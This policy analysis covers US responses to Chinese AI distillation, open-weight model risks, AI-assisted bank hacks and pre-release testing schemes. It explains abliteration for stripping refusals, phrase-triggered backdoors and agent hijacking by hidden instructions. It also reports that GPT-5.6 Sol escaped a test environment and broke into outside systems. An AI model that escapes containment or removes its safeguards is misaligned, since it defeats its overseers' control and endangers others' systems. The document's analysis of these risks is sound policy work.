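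The agencies may offer these companies intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which friendly attackers test the defences, and research that companies cannot do alone. They may also help to protect data centres and vet staff, and provide technical support of the kind defence contractors receive. The RAND researchers thought companies would need this kind of help against a determined state. But companies can decline it, and the memorandum sets no security level for developers to reach. Section 5(e) orders baseline AI security practices only for the government's own national security organisations.

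Staff vetting is the most delicate part, because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers and the memorandum does not specify whom to vet or how. A week after Trump signed it, Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff across the industry from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to reporting cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. That article recommends published rules based on how sensitive a person's access is.

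### Blocking copiers and sharing data

Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which copiers had often exploited. These checks have limited effect because resellers can replace a banned account immediately. One network that Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixing distillation requests with those of other customers. A developer can also buy transcripts instead of opening accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors.

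Changing how the model's service works may therefore be more effective than checking identities. In October Anthropic introduced a function that restricts users from editing a conversation's history, which makes reasoning harder to extract (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The three agencies went further and suggested that developers secretly make subtle changes to the answers they give suspected copiers. This could spoil the copier's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

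Sharing data lets one company recognise a network that another has already caught. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In its April memo, the White House also promised to share what the government knew about attacks, but Graylin and Rosenwasser called the memo's promised actions underwhelming. Toner favours sharing partly because it also helps companies catch hackers and fraudsters. She warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw resources away from preventing theft.

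### Sanctions and bills in Congress

On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. The Commerce Department had already held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee considered the company a national security risk.

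Just Security published an article arguing for the use of these powers because technical defences do not change Chinese companies' incentives. It recommends using the Entity List, a new sanctions order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the government's lists of companies tied to the Chinese military. Some of these measures are much stronger than others. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic says the company was still distilling Claude 18 months later. A listing restricts only exports, which may not include a hosted model's answers. Financial sanctions could do more damage because they can freeze a company's assets and cut it off from American customers and banks. Alibaba has far more to lose from such sanctions than a start-up that sells mainly in China.

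Two bills deal with distillation directly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has voted to send the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), introduced in April, to the full House. The BLADE Act (S. 5252), introduced in August, went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither had passed its chamber by November. Both cover only foreign adversaries and similar foreign entities, so neither would prohibit an American company from distilling a competitor's model.

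### Is distillation illegal?

American law offers developers little protection against distillation. In an article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Tiwari examines four kinds of legal claim and finds them all weak.

Copyright requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work generated by AI alone does not qualify. Trade secret law requires secrecy, but a developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. A contract that forbids customers from training competing models binds only those customers, not a company that buys the answers from one of them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access, which is hard to prove against a paying customer with a valid account.

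Trade secret law may help developers whose models are copied. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that using a bot to take so many could be improper. A developer might argue the same about millions of prompts, but it would have to persuade a court to extend the reasoning to customers it had allowed to prompt the model.

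Tiwari's hardest case for developers to win involves an honest customer who pays and keeps to the limits. Anthropic instead describes customers using false identities, and resellers hiding users in countries it does not serve. If it can prove this, claims of fraud or unauthorised access become considerably stronger. Those claims would address the deception without settling whether training on the model's answers was wrong. Anthropic might still struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

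### The charge of inconsistency

American developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) noted the settlement when Anthropic accused its Chinese rivals. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the court hearing the New York Times' case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. A week later the three security agencies called Chinese distillation malicious. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government can't consistently hold both positions.

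One reply is that the Chinese companies lied to get access and broke terms of service. This would distinguish them from a developer that trained on books it had bought, but not from one that downloaded pirated copies. Another reply is that the copiers use a model's answers to build a direct competitor, whereas a chatbot does not replace a novel. But many authors and newspapers suing AI companies say chatbots do compete with them.

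The government could object to distillation on national security grounds no matter who owns a model's answers, just as it restricts chip sales to China for military reasons even when the buyer pays in full. It would need to show that copying gives foreign forces useful abilities they would otherwise lack. PLA units have sought DeepSeek's models for cyber training and intelligence work, but no public evidence shows how much of the models' value for those tasks came from Claude or ChatGPT.

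## Foreign models that anyone can download

Anthropic can close the account of a company that is distilling Claude. But once that company has trained its own model and published the weights, nobody can cut off the people who download it. They need no account, and the developer never sees what they ask. If the developer takes the files down, existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

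A downloaded model's only safeguard is its training to refuse, which users can remove by retraining or abliteration. In abliteration, they compare the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it answers, then edit the weights to suppress the difference. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Once someone publishes the modified model, others can download it for free.

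Foreign open-weight models pose two dangers that call for different responses. Spies and criminals can use them against others, and Americans who run them may be relying on software with hidden flaws. Keeping Chinese models out of American offices may protect workers from those flaws, but a hacker abroad can still use the same models to attack them.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September 2026 someone began breaking into South Korean financial companies. The attacks came to light on 30 September and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for about 40,000 of these people and Shinhan Bank for about 25,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected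 customers and Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster pose as a lender. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank found signs of attempted break-ins but confirmed no leaks (The Korea Times, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

The attacker avoided the banks' core systems and targeted weaker ones connected to them. At one bank the target was a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another it was a system that supports employees' work on mobile phones.

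On 7 October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that it had traced the attacks to one internet address, where a server was running a program called ARTEX. The attacker had left a folder on that server open to anyone. It contained instructions in Chinese telling an AI model how to carry out penetration tests, trial break-ins that companies use to check their defences. The instructions included a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main base. More open folders there held records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools.

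ARTEX is an open-source program that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026. It uses a model of the user's choice, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, to look for flaws in a target's systems and plan how to break in. This attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. They also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from xAI, through Anthropic's Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Several headlines mentioned Claude because CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had asked it where to sell stolen Korean data. But the attacker was running other companies' models inside Claude Code, so it is unclear how many of the answers came from Claude.

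CrowdStrike did not attribute the attacks to any named group. It judged with moderate confidence, based on ARTEX and the Chinese prompts, that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. One prompt asked for a security researcher's CV and included personal details pointing to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

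Neither CrowdStrike nor the South Korean officials who spoke publicly in early October blamed a government. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned against assuming China was responsible just because the tool was Chinese, since people anywhere can download and modify Chinese models. The questions about where to sell the data suggest a criminal motive more strongly than the choice of software suggests a nationality.

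It is also uncertain how much of the work AI did. President Lee Jae-myung said that AI now let people without special skills hack easily, and Lim thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. But on 6 October the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. CrowdStrike's findings a day later show that the attacker used AI tools, but not how well the attacker would have managed without them.

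The House committees' report on Chinese open-weight models calls the South Korean case "an early warning". The case suggests that cheap Chinese models are now good enough to help an attacker break into several banks within days. It is weaker evidence about the risk from downloadable models, because press accounts of CrowdStrike's findings do not make clear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model privately or paid to use it online. DeepSeek could have closed the account if the attacker used the online service.

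The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign with a closer link to a state. Analysts attributed it with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators, who attacked government systems, supply chains and financial networks in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They were also preparing deceptive emails aimed at American government bodies. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. If Anthropic had shut the hackers out, they would have lost a tool they evidently found useful, but they would still have had the Chinese model that did their planning.

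### What the joint advisory covers

The US security agencies' best-known warning about Chinese AI companies is about distillation, not about running Chinese models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) is mainly for the American developers whose models Chinese companies copy. It describes a grey market of "transfer stations" (resellers that hide where a request comes from) and premium subscriptions that Chinese companies buy in bulk for teams to share. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

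The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that are active 24 hours a day and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once. Developers can then send a suspected copier's requests to a less capable model without telling the copier, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes it harder to judge which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

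The agencies warned in the advisory that advances in Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. This is a reason to worry about who else has the models, but it doesn't show that a Chinese model harms the company that runs it.

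### Hidden risks to American users

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said in April that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" that endanger Americans' data (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The phrase could refer to several kinds of vulnerability, some of which are much easier to guard against than others.

DeepSeek receives the data that companies enter into its online service, but not the data they process with downloaded weights on their own servers, unless other software on those servers passes it on. Many complaints about Chinese AI and data are therefore about the online services.

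The downloaded file could itself be dangerous, because some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. The delivery company DoorDash, which uses several Chinese models, told the House committees that it allows only secure formats. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, to make sure nobody has altered the file since it was published.

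Neither check would find a backdoor that the developer had trained into the model. Such a model might write sound code for most requests but insert a flaw that attackers could use when a request contained a particular phrase. The file would still match its fingerprint, and testers who did not know the phrase might never see the flaw. This is presumably the kind of risk the House committees meant when they wrote that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

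In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls this part of the committees' report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to find. The criticism is fair as far as the evidence goes, but the Chinese government could order its developers to add a backdoor and keep it secret, so a bank or a ministry has more reason to be cautious about Chinese models than Canadian ones. DoorDash's most useful precaution is probably to treat everything a model writes or proposes to do as untrusted, which limits the damage from both accidental and deliberate flaws.

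Testers have better evidence for a more ordinary risk, the hijacking of AI agents. In CAISI's tests, agents built on Chinese models were easier to hijack with instructions hidden in emails and documents than agents built on American models. Criminals could exploit this weakness even if no Chinese official planned it.

### The House committees' inquiry

The committees opened the inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and wrote to DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Over seven months they collected documents, written answers and records of the companies' own model tests. They also consulted AI developers, security executives, academics and federal agencies, some in classified briefings.

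Their report of 20 November has five findings. First, American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track. Second, businesses choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. Third, much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, and American data-labelling companies help by selling training data to Chinese developers. Fourth, Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent. Fifth, the risks described above are growing.

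The second finding has the strongest evidence, because the companies explained their own decisions. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support and told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the evidence covers only three companies, two of which had already attracted attention for using Chinese models, so it can't show how common the practice is.

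The committees used figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of American use there, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may be unusually sensitive to price, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. But it also excludes companies that run models on their own servers.

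The use of foreign models is hard to track. Anysphere disclosed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only after releasing it, so a business that used Cursor before the disclosure could have been using a Chinese model without knowing.

The committees compare dependence on Chinese models with dependence on telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. They note that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The comparison holds only in part, because a network operator needs Huawei for spare parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. Its users would lose the next version, however, and after a year without one they might fall well behind competitors. Removing a model could still be harder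 than removing network equipment, because companies adapt models, rename them and build them into other products.

### The case for open weights

American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy access online, according to Uren. For a company that answers millions of customer messages, that difference could decide whether AI is worth using. A company can also train an open-weight model on its own records without sending them to anyone, and it can't lose access to the model overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026.

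Publishing a model also helps outsiders find its faults. CAISI, for example, did not need Zhipu's help to test GLM-5.2. Researchers generally need the developer's permission to examine the inner workings of a leading closed model.

Downloadable models also help defenders. The hacking ability that alarms the House committees would help a small hospital find flaws in its own network, and such a hospital is unlikely to be among the partners Anthropic chose for Mythos. The committees investigated whether American defenders were having to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

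Attackers and defenders receive a published model on the same day, but an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many, often in old equipment that nobody can switch off. This hardly matters for most uses, such as customer service and translation, and the case for open weights there is strong. The case is weakest for the few models that can write working attacks by themselves.

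### Bans and limits at home

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Moolenaar welcomed the order and called on Congress to go further by passing the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would bar agencies from using AI from companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews security risks in government purchasing, would identify the systems concerned. The bill has exceptions for research and counterterrorism, as SecurityWeek reported, so government testers may still be able to study Chinese models.

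A ban on DeepSeek alone is hard to justify on security grounds, because Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba are also subject to the Chinese government. The House committees recommend extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models, both in federal systems and in contractors' work for the US government.

This would be easy for agencies that use few such models, but hard to apply to contractors. A contractor's programmers might use a tool with a Chinese model inside it, as Cursor's users did. The committees therefore recommend a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists both among the report's 12 recommendations, along with systematic testing of Chinese models. A bill of materials is accurate only if suppliers know and honestly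 report what they used, but without one a ban would mostly catch models that still had their original names.

The committees want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. They would also stop companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Restricting the models by function makes more sense than banning them completely, since a model that summarises customers' complaints can do much less damage than one that adjusts the pressure in a gas pipeline. Voluntary advice might not be enough. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to ignore security to save money.

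Some companies may voluntarily stop using Chinese models. Cursor told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor also has a commercial reason to do so, because its owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models.

In August, officials were considering restricting American companies' access to Chinese open models but had not agreed on what to do, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. A general ban would hurt American businesses most and would not stop foreign hackers, who would still have the models.

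### Where export rules still apply

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, these are mostly before publication, while its developer still needs chips, rented computing power or American models to copy, though the controls on all three are sometimes evaded.

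Export controls can do much less once a model has been published. Zhipu exports nothing from the United States when it puts its own weights online. The US government might try to make American websites such as Hugging Face remove the files, but copies would remain elsewhere, and the removal would inconvenience American users and testers most.

### An American alternative

The House committees' most ambitious recommendation is a national open-weight initiative. The government would provide public computing power and shared testing facilities, and developers would get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, also wants the United States to lead in open models, because otherwise China could become "the world's AI producer". Uren thinks American companies will keep turning to Chinese models unless they have a good domestic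 alternative.

A competitive American model would reduce dependence on China and the risk of Chinese backdoors, but it would not reduce hostile use and might increase it. PLA researchers adapted Meta's Llama within about a year of its release, and they could do the same with its successors. "Lawful access" to frontier models presumably means permission to distil them. If so, some of the abilities that American companies now try to keep from Chinese copiers would become available to everyone. The initiative's supporters can argue that an American model adds little because adversaries already have Chinese models of similar quality. That is convincing as long as the American model is no better at hacking than the best Chinese model already available, which testers could check before release.

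### Restraint in China

Chinese developers have begun to limit some of what they publish. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model. A delay like this can help defenders if they get to use the model first, but many organisations take months or years to install security fixes.

Moonshot removed cyber data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against a comparison score of 90.5%. Leaving out data is in principle a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because the model has less ability even if someone removes its refusals. But a model that programs well can still do much of a hacker's work, and a military unit with its own collection of attack code could train the missing skills back in. A 9.5-point difference on a company's own test is too little evidence that the model is safe to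 publish.

The Chinese government may impose limits too. Beijing drafted new export controls in October 2026, and the House committees noted reports that it had considered restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. If the final rules covered model weights, Beijing could block the release of a dangerous Chinese model, which Washington cannot do. But Beijing also has reasons not to restrict access. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and in July Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and sharing.

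Chinese restrictions would also affect the two dangers differently. They would keep the newest models from foreign criminals and from Iranian or North Korean units that rely on downloads, unless Beijing supplied those governments privately. American companies would lose their cheap supply of new models, much as the House committees fear. The PLA would presumably keep its access, and anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

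## What testing before release requires

Testing before release, also called pre-deployment testing, means examining a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before outsiders can use it. It matters because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, and a hosted model can do harm before its developer notices the misuse. No federal law requires this testing, but senators have proposed two compulsory schemes and the government has two voluntary ones.

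The older proposal is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced on 19 December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The newer one is S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which the Senate sent to its Commerce Committee in September 2025. The voluntary schemes are CAISI's agreements with developers and Executive Order 14409.

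| Scheme | Which models | Who tests | What the developer hands over | After a bad result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Over 10^26 training operations, with further conditions | The developer, using the government's test | Results, and more on request | Commerce may forbid release | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a forbidden model |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 training operations | The Energy Department | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request | The developer gets a report and may still release | At least $1 million a day |
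| CAISI agreements | Major new models from companies that sign | CAISI | Access before and after release | The developer decides | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Federal agencies, led by the NSA on which models count | Access for up to 30 days before trusted partners | Nothing specified | None |

### Which models the tests would cover

Both bills set the threshold for testing at 10^26 training operations. S. 5616 covers a model only if it is also general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking, and if people in the United States can use it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it would know early that its model would need testing. But as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below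 the threshold. Both S. 2938 and S. 5616 would leave any change in the threshold to Congress.

The executive order covers models based on a direct measure of their hacking ability, so training a model efficiently doesn't exempt it. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether a model is covered until someone has tested it, so the developer has to ask. The order allows this while the model is still under development.

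Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify, because developers can't plan for a limit they don't know.

The schemes also cover different dangers. The order covers only cyber ability. S. 5616 covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and bars officials from requiring tests for anything else. Neither would cover surveillance, the most common use among the Chinese cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. S. 2938 might, because testers would estimate the likelihood of every "adverse AI incident" on its list, including the risk of weaponisation, which the bill does not define.

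### Who runs the tests

S. 5616 would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $50 million and with staff on loan from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies. The office would design the test, but the developer would run it and submit the results. Officials would grade the results against a standard rubric and could ask for more material. Testing this way is relatively cheap, and the weights could normally stay on the developer's own servers.

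However, the developer would be waiting to launch the model and would want it to score low for danger. A test set up with little effort could make a dangerous model look safer, much as a missing prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, and officials who saw only the results might not notice.

The test in S. 5616 would measure uplift. Officials would set a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without any covered frontier model, and then measure how much the new model adds. A Chinese open-weight model that took more than 10^26 operations to train would itself be a covered model, because Americans can download it, so it would not count towards the baseline. An American developer could then fail the test for offering help that attackers already get free from the Chinese model.

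Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test models itself. It would use red teams (experts who attack a system as an enemy would) with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors". Their jailbreaks would have to be at least as good as those the department expected in the real world. Where feasible, outside assessors would also examine models without knowing whose they were.

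Access to the weights would make these tests much more realistic. Testers could retrain a model to stop refusing requests, as an army with a stolen copy would, and see what it could then do. But every copy in a government laboratory is another that a foreign intelligence service could steal, and S. 2938 sets no security standard for the material collected under it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the executive order, under which federal systems would also hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

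CAISI's testing depends on what each developer agrees to. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of results. CAISI widened the arrangements in May 2026.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. This would make the centre more permanent, since it now exists at the administration's discretion.

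The executive order gives the government access to a model for at most 30 days, with no guaranteed minimum. The period ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than when it reaches the public. The order sets no separate waiting period before public release. It lets officials help choose the partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can use a model to repair their systems before attackers get it.

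### After a bad result

S. 5616 is the only one of the four schemes that would let officials forbid a release. After a developer gave notice, the new office could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If the office found that the developer had not done enough about the listed risks, it could prohibit deployment but would have to explain why. The developer could then ask for a second review and could appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each of these steps would have its own 90-day limit.

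A developer that went through all three stages in turn could wait about nine months. That matches the longest published estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, so a rival might catch up in the meantime. The bill forbids the release of a model that officials have prohibited, but does not expressly forbid release while a review is under way. The Commerce Secretary would probably have to close that gap by setting timelines in regulations.

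S. 2938 sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that took part in the testing and gave the Energy Department everything it requested could release its model whatever the testers found. Their report would identify risks and recommend precautions, but the bill doesn't require the developer to take them.

Until Congress acted, a test that found a serious danger would not stop a release. The sponsors seem to have intended this, since the bill's stated purpose is to gather evidence for later regulation. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

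The bill also sets no deadline for testing. A developer that has complied with every request could apparently release a model before the tests are finished. An official could delay a release by continuing to request material, because the developer may not deploy the model until it has supplied everything requested.

S. 5616 sets a maximum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a very large company might treat as a cost of doing business. Its prison term for knowingly releasing a forbidden model would be harder to accept. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, with no upper limit, and applies it to a developer that refuses to take part even if it has released nothing.

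### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when Trump had signed the executive order but agencies had not yet designed the order's voluntary framework. GPT-5.6 has three models, and Sol is the most capable. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, two weeks after the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to withhold its newest models from foreigners.

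The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office raised national security concerns about GPT-5.6. The government asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of customers that the government would approve case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Officials reportedly wanted American intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments could get the models.

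OpenAI said publicly that Sol had improved most in cybersecurity but remained below the company's "critical" threshold. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own safeguards and planned two more weeks of testing by people.

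*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. OpenAI described the approval process as sending names to the government and getting feedback. It called its participation voluntary and said the limits were a temporary step until the framework was ready. But it said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

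On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited preview had lasted 12 days.

The executive order lets the government examine a model before trusted partners receive it, but partners were already using the GPT-5.6 models while officials were deciding whether everyone else could. It is also unclear what persuaded officials to approve the release. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, complained that nobody knew what had made GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

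Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, GPT-5.6 Sol had reportedly broken into Hugging Face's systems. A model can cause this kind of harm while its developer is still testing it, so a decision about release can come too late to prevent it.

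### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and said companies would discuss it at a meeting on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as the order had requested.

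Neither companies nor the government have to publish the results or say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so companies can take part without the public finding out. One case is known because Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review. He called the process "productive", but his company's product was under review, and he did not say what the testers had found.

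In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for UK AISI because British testers helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework.

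S. 5616 would have required more openness without making the test questions public. The review office would have sent Congress its marking rubrics, along with yearly figures on the number and outcomes of its reviews.

### The licensing dispute

Critics on the left and right say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them, without explicit authority from Congress. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has described it as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

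Londoño and Conner object to different things. Londoño opposes formal approval of AI models, which he compares to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, but thinks an informal system may be worse, because a regulator under a statute has to base its decisions on technical grounds, give reasons and hear appeals. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Conner worries that a president could use the same power to help a favoured company, or give one political party early access before an election, though Conner doesn't claim that either has happened.

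The White House wrote in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section describes what developers "would be able to" do and sets no penalty for those who do none of it.

That description of the order is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. The disclaimer applies only to that section and does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against a company that refuses to take part. Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials had treated a voluntary scheme as compulsory.

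Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to an October Cato Institute article. A company that heard this would have good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

Londoño concludes that companies that avoid the tests will face retaliation. Anthropic had worked with government testers before releasing Fable 5, and its experience suggests a slightly different conclusion, that cooperating does not protect a company if officials later change their minds. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the August framework, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen to one that did.

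"Licensing in practice" still describes the release of GPT-5.6 quite well. OpenAI wanted an open launch, limited it when the government asked, and released the model to the general public after officials approved. The process lacked the published criteria, fixed deadline and right of appeal that usually come with a licence. S. 5616, which would have given the government an explicit power to refuse, included a deadline and an appeal.

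Trump has since put more emphasis on self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord with him. Under the accord, developers should monitor their models' abilities during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and report to a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

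The accord creates no legal duty and does not require a government test before release. According to the Cato Institute article, no agency is clearly responsible for checking whether companies keep such commitments, and nothing defines when a company has broken them.

### What Congress has done

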